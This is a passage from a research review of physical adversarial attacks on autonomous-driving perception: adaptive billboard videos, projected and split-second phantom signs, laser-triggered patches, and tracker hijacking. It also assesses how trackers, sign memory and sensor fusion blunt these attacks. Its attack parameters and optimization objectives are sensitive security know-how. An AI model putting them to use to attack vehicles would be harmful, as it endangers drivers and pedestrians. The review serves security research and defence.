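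*Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?* (Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller advantage for adaptive patterns. Adaptive targeted attacks outperformed static ones by more than 10% overall and by up to 15% for some classes. The comparison became less clear once the study included the probability that a defender detects the attack.

*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a screen on one moving vehicle that makes another vehicle's detector misclassify separate objects, such as traffic signs. The attacker does not have to alter the sign, but both the screen and the sign must be in the camera's view.

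### Billboards that steer a driving model

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into steering and speed commands, without separate software to detect objects and plan a route. An attacker only needs to show it a picture that shifts the steering command, and does not have to make it misread a sign.

In *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019), a billboard shows adversarial video to an approaching car. According to NYU Tandon, the researchers' university, the video adapts to the car's position and heading relative to the billboard, and the attack uses the way the car moves to steer it along a path the attacker chose.

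The general problem can be written in a few symbols. Let s be the car's current position and heading, b the billboard's picture, V(s, b) the resulting camera image and F the driving model. Let u* be the steering command that would move the car toward the attacker's path. The attacker looks for the picture that minimizes

average over r of [F(V_r(s, b)) − u*]²

where r stands for random changes in view, lighting and weather. The car moves a little, s changes, and the attacker chooses the next picture for the new position. A billboard could do this while the car approaches or select from pictures computed for different positions beforehand.

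Small steering errors matter because they add up. If a car's axles are 2.7 meters apart, turning the front wheels by one extra degree moves the car sideways by about 2.9 meters over the next 30 meters, almost the width of a lane. A driving model would normally steer back as the car left its lane, so each new picture on the billboard has to outweigh this correction while the billboard grows and moves across the camera's image. Once the car has passed the billboard, the attacker loses control, and the model may steer the car back into its lane if there is still time.

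The attack took place in simulation. In a presentation of *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, Shah identifies the simulator as CARLA and says the driving model was trained by conditional imitation learning. Such a model learns from recorded driving which commands to give for a camera image and a navigation instruction. The results support the idea that a billboard can take over the steering of this type of model, but they are weaker evidence that the attack would work on a real road, where glare, pulsed light and errors in locating the car would all affect the picture.

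In a later journal article, *Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards* (2022), Patel and colleagues call the attack "physically-realizable", meaning that a real billboard could show the pictures. This is a weaker claim than saying that the pictures have steered a real car.

### Projected people and signs

Phantoms require no computed pattern. The central work on them is *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), in which Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). One was the Tesla Model X, with two generations of its driving computer (HW 2.5 and HW 3). The other was the Mobileye 630, a camera that warns the driver but does not control the car.

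In one test, the researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla with HW 2.5 toward it with the cruise control set to 18 miles per hour (29 kilometers per hour). The car detected a pedestrian and braked to 14 miles per hour (23 kilometers per hour) but did not stop. A Tesla also recognized a projected car as a real one.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a solid pedestrian because none was there. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and reacts to what the camera detects even if the other sensors do not confirm it. They did not have access to the software, so this is a guess.

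Projected road signs triggered false notifications from the Mobileye 630. Drives at different hours showed that projected phantoms work best after dark. A screen can show the same picture in brighter surroundings.

### Signs that appear for a fraction of a second

A sign that stays on a billboard is easy for drivers to notice and report. Nassi and colleagues therefore tested how briefly a phantom could appear and still cause a reaction. They call such a brief display a split-second phantom attack.

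They made 24 videos for a projector running at 24 frames per second. A stop sign appeared for one frame of every second (about 42 milliseconds) in the first video, two frames in the second, and so on up to the full second in the last. Within each video, the sign started one frame later every second, so that the result would not depend on when it appeared. They played the videos on a white screen 2 meters in front of a Tesla and counted how often the car detected the sign.

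The Tesla detected every sign that lasted ten frames (about 417 milliseconds) or longer. If the researchers played each video once, the ten-frame sign appeared 15 times, and signs lasting at least that long appeared 120 times in total. That is good evidence for the ten-frame threshold under these conditions, but a large sign 2 meters from the car is much easier to recognize than one beside a road.

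Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) also gives 0.42 seconds as the duration that reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye device. The table converts the durations into frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera, and into the distance a car travels at 50 kilometers per hour:

| Test | Duration | Camera frames | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
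| Mobileye 630 | 125 ms | 3.75 | 1.7 m |
| Tesla, reliable detection | 417 ms | 12.5 | 5.8 m |
| Tesla, billboard test | 500 ms | 15 | 6.9 m |

A camera with a short exposure would record the 125-millisecond sign in only three or four frames. The cameras in the two systems may run at other frame rates, so this estimate shows the scale of the attack, not how many frames either system needs.

For the billboard test, the researchers put a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road to stand in for a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement with a stop sign inserted in the upper left corner for 500 milliseconds. A Tesla with HW 3, driving on Autopilot, detected the sign and stopped.

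According to the project's website, the stop sign that stopped the Tesla was shown for 125 milliseconds. This conflicts with the detailed description of the test, and Vumetric reports that duration for Mobileye. The 500-millisecond figure is more plausible because it is longer than the duration at which the Tesla detected every sign.

On a real road, the attacker would need to control an internet-connected billboard. According to the website, a dedicated algorithm can hide a phantom in any advertisement, and the Mobileye 630 also responded to a phantom in an advertisement. A person looking straight at a sign can see it even if it appears for only half a second or an eighth of a second, so the attack relies on drivers looking elsewhere or ignoring what they see in an advertisement.

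Nassi and colleagues sent their findings to Tesla and Mobileye in a series of emails. Both companies have since introduced newer systems, so the tests cannot show how a current car would respond.

### A faithful picture instead of a perturbation

A model that detects a phantom stop sign has identified the image correctly, unlike a model fooled by an adversarial perturbation. A person also sees a stop sign, but does not stop because they understand that it is part of an advertisement or a patch of light on a wall.

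Object detectors recognize objects by learned shapes, edges and colors, all of which a good picture reproduces. Their training images usually do not include projections labeled as fake, so the detectors do not learn to distinguish a sign from a picture of one. The problem occurs even without an attacker, as when the detector Faster R-CNN marked people in printed advertisements as pedestrians.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes the same distinction for lane markings. In its tests, a projector cast false lane lines onto the road in front of a self-driving platform, starting five seconds into the run. The paper describes the lines as plausible features that exploit what the model is supposed to do, whereas computed pixel changes exploit its weaknesses.

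The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the model or a search for a pattern that fools it. A pattern like that of Hoory and colleagues can fail on another detector, but a picture of a stop sign should work on any detector that recognizes stop signs well and does not check whether they are real. *Ghost Attack* (2026) argues that sharper sensors increase the danger because they capture the false picture more faithfully, although they also capture more of the brick or asphalt beneath a projection. The paper applies the idea to face recognition with an image in free space, which requires neither the real person nor a computed pattern.

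A perturbation can make a real sign or pedestrian disappear, but a phantom can only add one. Unlike a perturbation, a phantom also has to be recognizable, so people can see it too.

A phantom can also be printed, without a light source. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attacker who breaks into a computer network and adds a road sign to an advertisement before it goes to print. Every passing driver-assistance system can then react to the sign, but the attacker cannot choose when it appears or remove the evidence by switching it off.

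## How light and screens compare with printed perturbations

Unlike print, light and screens let an attacker decide when an attack starts and ends, but someone has to power and aim the equipment. In the table, modulated light means flickering lamps and pulsed lasers:

| | Print | Projection | Modulated light | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of timing | None once in place | Attacker switches it on and off | Attacker, but stripes must match the camera's timing | Whoever controls the display |
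| Adapting the pattern | Fixed | Can switch between finished patterns | Limited to tints and stripes | Any picture at any time |
| Power and line of sight | No power; camera must see the print | High power; clear line to the object | Low for lasers, higher for lamps; clear line to the object or lens | Power for the panel; camera must see the panel |
| Ambient light | Needs some, then keeps its contrast | Fades as ambient light grows | Lamps fade; a laser aimed into the lens can work in daylight | Televisions fade in sunlight, LED billboards less |
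| Visibility to people | Constant, but can resemble graffiti | Visible while on | Flicker can be too fast to see, but the source may be visible | Visible while the picture is on |
| Persistence | Until someone removes it or it weathers | Until the source goes off | Until the source goes off | Until the picture changes |
| Evidence left behind | The print itself | Equipment, camera footage | Equipment, camera footage | Display, stored files, camera footage |

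### Reflected light and added light

Ink changes how much light a surface reflects. Suppose two neighboring points have reflectances l₁ and l₂. Under ambient light α, the ratio of the light they send to the camera is

(l₁ · α) / (l₂ · α) = l₁ / l₂

The ambient light cancels out. A projector leaves the reflectance l unchanged and adds light. If it adds β to one of two points on a uniform surface, the ratio is

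l · (α + β) / (l · α) = 1 + β/α

which approaches 1 as the ambient light grows.

In this example, two pixels each show one point on a gray surface that reflects 50% of the light. In the printed version, ink lowers the reflectance at the second point to 10%. In the projected version, a projector adds 1,000 lux at the first point only. The camera has a gamma of 2.2 and sets its exposure so that the brighter pixel just reaches 255.

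| Pattern | Ambient light | Reflected light (lumens per square meter) | Ratio | Pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print | 100 lux | 50 and 10 | 5 | 255 and 123 |
| Print | 10,000 lux | 5,000 and 1,000 | 5 | 255 and 123 |
| Projection | 100 lux | 550 and 50 | 11 | 255 and 86 |
| Projection | 10,000 lux | 5,500 and 5,000 | 1.1 | 255 and 244 |

In dim light, the projector produces stronger contrast than the print. In bright light, the projector's contrast falls to 11 brightness levels, while the print looks the same. The ink also makes the surface it covers darker than the bare surface, which the projector cannot do.

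Printed perturbations also have optical limits. They are useless in complete darkness, and glare can hide them on a glossy surface. Wang and colleagues point out that a flat patch works only from certain directions. An attacker can cover more directions by painting or wrapping the whole object.

### Where print has the advantage

Wang and colleagues consider an attack stealthier and more dangerous if it leaves the object untouched. However, an attacker has to reach a sign only once to attach a sticker, whereas a projector has to stay near the sign for as long as the attack lasts.

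Printed patterns also move with the object, so a sticker on a car stays aligned at any speed, whereas a slight shift of the object spoiled VIPA's projected patterns. Print is therefore the cheaper and steadier choice for an attacker who wants to affect every passing car for weeks. Being able to change the pattern may also add little. In the tests of screens on a car, a static picture gave the best result.

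### Stealth, selectivity and evidence

*Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) describes light-based attacks as instantaneous and infers that they are inherently stealthier than patches. A brief attack gives people less time to notice it, but a bright pattern on a sign at dusk may attract more attention than a sticker that resembles graffiti. Gnanasambandam and colleagues concluded that their projection could not go unnoticed, and neither GhostStripe nor the pulsed-laser attack was tested with human observers. Settling the question would require showing people both kinds of attack for realistic lengths of time.

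There is better evidence that some projections are harder for software to detect. Lovisotto and colleagues report that their patterns evaded SentiNet, a detector of adversarial patches, more than 95% of the time. SentiNet looks for a small region that dominates the model's decision, and their pattern covered the whole sign. The advantage comes from the pattern's size, so a printed poster covering the sign might also evade SentiNet.

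Lovisotto and colleagues argue that an attacker can target specific vehicles by switching the projector on and off. The attack is selective only in time, because the pattern can mislead every car whose camera sees the sign while the projector is on. Light aimed into one camera's lens is more selective because it does not reach other cars.

The claim that a projection leaves no traces rests on argument rather than measurement. The pattern disappears with the light, but a car that stores its video keeps a record, and witnesses may have seen the equipment. On a hacked billboard, the picture file or a log of what played may survive. No one knows how often investigators could reconstruct an attack from such evidence.

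### Printed patches that respond to a trigger

An attacker can combine a printed patch with a brief signal. The patch stays in place but has no effect until the signal changes how the camera records it. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses ultrasound as the signal. Many cameras have motion sensors that help steady the picture. Ultrasound can make these sensors report movement that is not happening, and the camera blurs the image when it tries to correct for that movement.

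To compute the patch, the researchers minimized, in simplified notation,

average of [L_pos + λ · L_neg]

L_pos is small when the model outputs the attacker's chosen answer on the blurred image, and L_neg is small when the model behaves normally without that blur. The weight λ balances the two.

In driving tests, the patch and the blur together hid a stop sign in every frame of the attack's best 150-frame stretch, while the blur alone hid an unpatched sign in only 3.3% of frames. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether movement and vibration from ordinary driving could trigger the patch. Even in the 150-frame stretches with the most accidental triggers, this happened in only 0.2% to 2.2% of frames on average. This is good evidence of selectivity, although the car drove no faster than 15 kilometers per hour.

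The attack becomes less effective with distance. With the loudspeakers at the roadside, it hid the sign in all of the best 50 frames at up to 6 meters, but in 70% at 7 meters. It made the detector report a sign that was not there in 98% of frames at 5 meters and 48% at 7 meters.

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses triggers that need no access to the camera. In one version, a flashlight costing less than $17 shines colored light on a patch attached to a stop sign. One color is meant to hide the sign, and another is meant to make the detector report a different object. The same patch has to achieve every goal and also do nothing in ordinary light, so each added goal leaves fewer usable patterns.

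The physical results were well below the simulated ones. A trial counted as a full success only if the patch met both goals and was harmless without the colored light:

| Detector | Simulation | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 85.9% | 45.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 71.9% | 48.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 80.3% | 36.7% |

The attack hid the sign in more than 96% of physical trials but produced the chosen wrong label in only 59% to 69%. Without colored light, the detectors were right in 84% to 94% of trials, so the patch was not reliably harmless. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is weaker in daylight and less stealthy than an earlier sticker attack.

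Their other version uses a traffic cone as the trigger. When the cone stood within 5 centimeters of the stop sign, the attack hid the sign from YOLOv5 in 95.5% of frames. At 15 to 20 centimeters, the rate was 51.5%, and beyond 30 centimeters the cone had almost no effect. An attacker can therefore switch a printed patch on and off without any light source, though only by placing an object precisely.

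### L-HAWK: a patch and a laser

*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) replaced the sound with a laser, which reaches much farther. The laser shines into a car's camera in pulses, which leave a colored stripe across the image because of the rolling shutter. The printed patch is harmless in a normal image but becomes adversarial when the stripe covers it.

The stripe's brightness varies with distance, angle and ambient light, so a patch computed for one stripe may not respond to another. Liu and colleagues therefore optimize the patch δ and the stripe t together. In simplified notation, they minimize

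average over x and η of [a · ℓ_attack(x, δ, t + η) + b · ℓ_benign(x, δ)]

Here x is an image containing the patch, and η is stray laser light that scatters inside the lens. The loss ℓ_attack is small when the attack works under the stripe, and ℓ_benign is small when the model behaves normally without the stripe. The weights a and b balance the two losses. Further terms keep the patch smooth, printable and similar to an ordinary picture.

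The search first improves the patch using randomly chosen stripes, then keeps the patch fixed and looks for the stripe that suits it best. The next round uses only stripes from similar conditions, which narrows the search without tying the patch to one exact brightness.

To make the simulated stripes realistic, the researchers measured the stray light by comparing camera frames from before and during laser exposure. In simulation, optimizing only the patch succeeded on 15.2% of images, joint optimization on 41.8%, and joint optimization with measured stray light on 94.4%. Adding the measured stray light thus raised the success rate about twice as much as joint optimization had. But the test images contained the same kind of stray light, which put patches computed without it at a disadvantage.

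For the main road test, a car drove toward the patch at 5 kilometers per hour in about 500 lux of ambient light. The researchers recorded roughly 300 frames per run and scored only the most successful stretch. The table averages the white-box results for three detectors, each with its own patch:

| Goal | Best 50 frames | Best 150 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a stop sign | 100% | 98.0% |
| Make the detector see an object that is not there | 83.3% | 44.4% |
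| Change the detected object to a chosen one | 68.7% | 34.4% |

The paper's headline success rate of 91.9% at 50 meters is the average for the first two goals over the best 50 frames, although the figures in the table average 91.7%. Including the third goal lowers the average to 84%. Fifty frames last 1.7 seconds, during which the car moved only 2.3 meters.

The 50 meters is the distance between the laser and the car. The patch was about 35 meters from the laser and at most 15 meters from the camera. These distances suggest that all three were roughly in line, in which case the car was 50 meters from the laser only at the start and about 36 meters away at the end. The test therefore does not support the paper's claim of success beyond 50 meters. In a separate test with a stationary car, the attack had almost no effect when the patch was more than 12 meters away, because the patch looked too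 small. The laser lets the attacker stand farther back, but the attack still requires the car to be close to the patch.

Liu and colleagues compare their result with TPatch's 59% success rate at 7 meters, where the sound was already too weak. At 5 meters, TPatch's success rate was 98% to 100%.

As the car's speed rose from 10 to 50 kilometers per hour, the share of frames in which the attack hid the sign fell from 100% to 84%, and the share with a false object fell from 85.3% to 52%. The researchers aimed the laser by hand through a telescope. In a separate aiming test at 20 kilometers per hour, they kept it on the lens only 65.3% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 100% hiding rate they report at that speed.

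Liu and colleagues do not report how often the laser stripe hid a stop sign without a patch. They suggest that the green stripe made the red sign easier to hide, so the patch may explain only part of their strongest result. A stripe alone is unlikely to create a false stop sign, so the false signs they created are better evidence that the patch mattered.

Without the laser, the patch behaved as intended in 99.1% of frames on average. This figure also comes from the best stretch of each recording, although the worst stretch would better show whether a patch is harmless. The researchers tested one car at a time, so they did not confirm that a second car would be unaffected during an attack, though the narrow beam makes this plausible.

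Placing the stripe accurately is difficult without feedback from the camera, as in the laser attack on traffic lights. A wider stripe covers the patch more often, but it can disrupt detection of everything else in view.

Three patch detectors flagged the patch in only 2.5% to 4.7% of cases without the laser, but in at least 99% with it, so an automated inspection of the road before an attack would probably miss the patch. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the laser is easier to notice at close range and in dim surroundings. After the attack, the patch remains by the road as evidence unless the attacker removes it.

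## From a misread frame to a wrong driving decision

Driving systems rarely act on a single frame. A detector finds objects in each frame, and a tracker links detections of the same object over time and estimates its position and speed. Some systems also store signs they have detected, or compare the camera's results with a map, radar or lidar. A planner then decides whether to brake or steer, and in most cars on sale the driver can override it. An attack has to get past all of these to change how the car moves.

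### Several frames for one decision

Suppose a system acts on a label only if at least 8 of 10 frames have it. If the attack succeeds in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, it succeeds overall with probability

45 · p⁸ · (1 − p)² + 10 · p⁹ · (1 − p) + p¹⁰

A frame-level rate of 75% gives 53%, and a rate of 94% gives 98%. Hiding an object from a tracker can be harder. Many trackers drop an object only after a set number of misses in a row, and one correct detection restarts the count. The chance of k misses in a row is pᵏ:

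| Frame-level success | At least 8 of 10 frames | 5 frames in a row | 40 frames in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 75% | 53% | 24% | 0.001% |
| 94% | 98% | 73% | 8% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 95% | 67% |

These figures apply to one set of ten frames, but a car that approaches a sign for three seconds at 30 frames per second records nine separate sets. At a frame-level success rate of 75%, the attack succeeds on at least 8 of 10 frames in at least one set 99.9% of the time, but in all nine sets only 0.3% of the time. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends on whether the attack must work once or throughout the approach.

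Consecutive real frames are nearly identical, so their errors are not independent and come in runs. Suppose an attack fools 75% of frames because it fools every frame in three approaches out of four and none in the fourth. It then passes the 8-of-10 test in 75% of approaches, compared with 53% if frames were independent, and produces 40 misses in a row in 75%, compared with 0.001%. At a frame-level rate of 94%, the same kind of correlation lowers success on the 8-of-10 test from 98% to 94%. Correlation helps an attack that would otherwise rarely reach the threshold and slightly hurts one that would nearly always reach it.

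Errors can also cluster by distance. An attack that hides a stop sign in every frame until the car is 25 meters away, and in none after that, can have a high average success rate even though the car detects the sign in time on every approach. GhostStripe's timing control helps the attacker because it keeps the wrong label the same from frame to frame.

### Stop signs in a simulated driving system

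Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how errors in individual frames affect a complete driving system. They placed printed adversarial stop signs beside a road, filmed them from 45 to 4 meters away, and measured how often four detectors missed them in each of nine distance ranges. They then discarded detections at the same rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, and drove at 25 to 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 kilometers per hour).

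None of the five attacks made the car run the stop sign, although four of them had success rates between 41% and 71%, averaged over the distance ranges. The 71% was for YOLOv2, which never detected even an unaltered sign in five of the nine ranges, so the average counts ordinary misses as successful attacks.

The attacks failed because they worked mainly at long range. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 meters to stop. Under one of the attacks, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 meters, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to brake.

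Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to work at the distances that matter. A sign's size s in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames in which it has size s is proportional to 1/s². Earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally often during the calculation. The new version used the 1/s² distribution, limited to distances between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector could find the sign. The table gives the share of ten simulated runs in which the car ran the stop sign:

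| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Against YOLOv5, the redesign raised the attack's average success rate only from 41% to 62%. At that rate, the redesigned attack caused violations in up to 100% of runs, while the original attack had caused none against YOLOv2 despite a 71% success rate.

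How hard the planner braked also affected the outcome. In a test at 35 miles per hour with a tracker that drops an object after five misses, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 50% of runs when the car braked gently (3.4 m/s²) and in none when it braked hard (6 m/s²). A gentle stop takes about 36 meters instead of 20, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack worked better.

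The simulation chose at random whether to discard each detection, treating frames within a distance range as independent. Real errors cluster in consecutive frames, which could make a tracker drop the sign more often at the same average error rate, so the original attacks may be somewhat more dangerous than the zeros suggest. In a simulated test with pedestrians, frame-level errors from an earlier printed T-shirt attack caused collisions in 47% of runs on average.

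### Light that misleads the tracker

An attacker can also exploit the tracker, which predicts where an object will be in the next frame and matches the prediction to a nearby detection. If an attack replaces the true box with one slightly to the side, the tracker treats the shift as movement. It then continues the track in that direction, and the true box may be too far away to match when it reappears. If the shift gives a stopped car's track a false sideways speed of 1.5 meters per second, a tracker that keeps unmatched tracks for 60 frames at 30 frames per second would move the car's predicted position 3 meters to the side, almost the width of a lane.

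*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) introduced this kind of attack and tested it on recorded driving video. The attack succeeded almost every time when it targeted three consecutive frames, while attacks on detection alone succeeded at most 25% of the time.

In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) carried out this attack with a screen on the back of a car. The screen played an advertising video with the adversarial patch in four or five frames. A printed patch would not work because the false box has to move in a particular sequence. This is stronger evidence that a changing picture helps than the earlier tests with screens on a car, where a static pattern did best.

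The attack succeeded in 79% of tests with a real vehicle, while an earlier method, which Ma and colleagues reproduced, never worked. In a simulator running Apollo, the attack caused collisions in 72.5% of runs when it made an obstacle appear to move out of the car's path, and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3% when it made one appear to move into the path. The attacker needs full access to the detector and must know when the tracker accepts a match. The physical tests measured the tracker's output, so the evidence for collisions and emergency stops comes only from simulation.

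In *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2022) used a projector to attack Siamese trackers, which follow an object by its appearance. The projected pattern makes the tracker follow another part of the scene instead. The attack succeeded in 80.8% to 89% of real-world tests and took 0.3 to 3 seconds on average. However, the projector had to be able to alter 63% to 82% of the surroundings, which would be difficult on an open road. Ma and colleagues also point out that Siamese trackers follow a single object, while driving systems have to track many at once.

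Both papers repeat a claim that an attack on detection alone must succeed in 98% of 60 consecutive frames to affect a system with a tracker. That standard is far too strict for some trackers. With the settings Wang and colleagues used, the driving software Autoware drops an object after five misses.

Other projector attacks are designed to slow the software down. *SlowPerception* (2024) projects patterns meant to increase the time needed for detection and tracking. Purdue University's *Purdue researchers uncover vulnerability in autonomous vehicle vision systems* describes DetStorm, an attack that floods the camera's view with false objects. It delayed the system by up to 8.1 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometers per hour would cover 112 meters. A typical delay may be much shorter. These attacks don't require any particular wrong label, so a frame-level success rate is a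 poor measure of their effect.

### Printed attacks on four commercial cars

The largest test on commercial cars used printed patterns. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. The paper does not identify the four but lists five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one recognized both.

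The researchers reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign. They computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, because they had no access to the cars' software. The three attacks, two detectors and five combinations of car and sign gave 30 tests, each repeated three times. The cars drove past the signs at 5 miles per hour (8 kilometers per hour) on the roof of a parking structure, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

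| Car | Sign | Successful attacks out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 |
| C2 | Stop | 2 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | 0 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | 0 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | 0 |

The two successful attacks worked in all three repetitions, and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, attacks computed on one research model and tested on another had an average success rate of 51.6%. One of the attacks that failed on all four cars had fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle in its original paper. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had also reported success with printed signs against a commercial car. The newer results suggest that success on one car does not reliably predict success on others.

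Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts all sales of the five candidate brands, although the researchers tested only one model each from four of them.

### Memory of signs already detected

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. These cars had stored the sign's type and position, and cleared the record only after passing that position. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

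This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to prevent every detection that could be stored. It makes adding a false sign easier, because one stored detection is enough. Wang and colleagues turned this into two new measures. They divide the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the system to store a sign:

m = d / (v · t)

Here d is the distance from which the system can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time needed to store a detection. If f₁ to f_m are the frame-level success rates in the segments, then in simplified notation

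success in hiding = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

success in adding = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_m)

With five segments and the same rate in each, the two kinds of attack have very different chances:

| Frame-level success | Hiding a sign | Adding a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 75% | 24% | 99.9% |
| 94% | 73% | over 99.9% |

The researchers applied the measure for hiding to three printed stop-sign attacks with full access to the detectors. The measured success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1%, and from 47.5% to 5.2%. The third attack hid the sign in 74.5% of frames at 25 to 30 meters but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 meters, where a system with memory would almost certainly have stored the sign.

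The measures depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 30 meters in about two seconds. If the system needs one second to store a sign, an attack that succeeds on 90% of frames hides the sign 79% of the time. If the system needs 0.05 seconds, the same attack hides it about 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues averaged over this whole range, so their results do not predict what would happen with a particular car. The formulas also treat segments as independent.

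Memory cannot explain all the failures on the commercial cars. All six attacks failed on C1, the only car without memory, while C2, which had memory, was the only car that any attack fooled. Many of the patterns may not have worked on the cars' detectors.

The study did not test whether the system keeps the first label it stores or overwrites it with later detections. In the first case, an attack that swaps one sign for another has to work at long range. In the second, a speed limit attack has to work just before the car passes the sign.

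### What the print results mean for light

The commercial tests do not show how the same cars would respond to attacks with light. None of them used a lamp, laser or screen, and they took place in strong daylight, where a projected pattern like SLAP's would have been far too weak. Light can also affect parts of the system that a printed pattern does not, such as the shutter or the fusion of exposures. An infrared attack might work on one car and fail on another because only the second car's camera has an infrared filter.

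Sign memory should also affect light attacks, though. To hide a sign, a projector has to be on before the car first detects the sign and stay on throughout the approach. A brief flash is better suited to adding a sign. Commercial systems have accepted phantoms lasting less than half a second, but the memory test showed each sign for at least one second, so it is unclear whether the newer cars would store such a short phantom.

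### Radar, lidar and maps

A system can check the camera against other sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) explains that lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points, while radar uses radio waves to measure distance, speed and direction. Radar works well in fog and rain, but its picture is coarser.

In early fusion, the software combines sensor data before looking for objects. In late fusion, each sensor's software finds objects separately, and the system then matches the results, for example by checking whether a lidar box overlaps a camera box.

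Radar and lidar can help when an attack hides an object or makes a false one appear. A car hidden from a detector still reflects radio waves and laser pulses, and a pedestrian projected onto the road has no height in the lidar data. Neither sensor can correct errors about color or text. A lidar with beams 0.1 degrees apart would hit a 75-centimeter sign 30 meters away at about 14 points across its width, enough to locate the sign but too few to read it. Radar and lidar can confirm that a traffic light is there, but not whether it is red or green. They therefore can't detect a laser stripe that changes a traffic light's apparent color, or infrared light that changes the apparent number on a speed limit sign.

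A map may contain speed limits and the positions of stop signs, so it can help a car detect some of these errors, such as a phantom sign. But it may lack temporary signs, and it does not contain a traffic light's current color. For 12 of 13 car brands, Wang and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or on websites that the cars combine the camera with other sources to recognize signs. A map could not have helped the cars in their test, because the signs were there only temporarily.

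When sensors disagree, the system needs a rule for deciding whether to brake. If it brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle, a phantom can stop the car. If it brakes only when two sensors agree, creating a convincing phantom becomes harder, but hiding a real obstacle becomes easier because the attacker has to fool only one sensor. Khan and colleagues therefore call the fusion rules a new dependency that attackers can target. Only a few of the 48 studies they reviewed examined such attacks. Their own demonstration, which combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals, is a simulation.

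### The planner and the driver

A planner can ignore a false object outside the car's path or slow down while the evidence is unclear. However, *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites work in which seemingly harmless conditions made cautious planners stop and stay stopped, so an attacker could block a road without causing a crash.

In a car with driver assistance, the driver may see a stop sign that the dashboard fails to display, and can still brake. Sudden braking for a phantom leaves the driver less time to intervene. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, a car going 50 kilometers per hour travels 21 meters in that time. A driverless taxi has no one to correct either error.

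### How far the tests with light have gone

Most light-based experiments have ended with a recognition model's output, even when the camera was in a moving car:

| Farthest stage tested | Studies |
|---|---|
| Recognition of stationary objects | Gnanasambandam and colleagues; Huang and Ling; Han and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues (model car) |
| Recognition from a moving car | Lovisotto and colleagues; Guo and colleagues; Yan and colleagues; Zimmer and colleagues; L-HAWK |
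| Tracking in real scenes | Muller and colleagues; Ma and colleagues |
| Driver-assistance display in a parked car | Domeke and colleagues |
| Steering or braking in simulation | Patel and colleagues; Ma and colleagues |
| Braking of a commercial car | Nassi and colleagues |

In these experiments, only phantoms changed how a full-size car drove. The computed patterns, stripes and infrared squares have not been shown to do so. Testing recognition with a moving camera is more realistic because the view changes, but it does not show how a tracker or planner would have handled the errors.

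### Evidence of use outside research

Guesmi and colleagues write that adversarial attacks "have manifested in real-world scenarios". Their example is a printed image that still fools classifiers under different lighting, which is a physical experiment rather than a crime.

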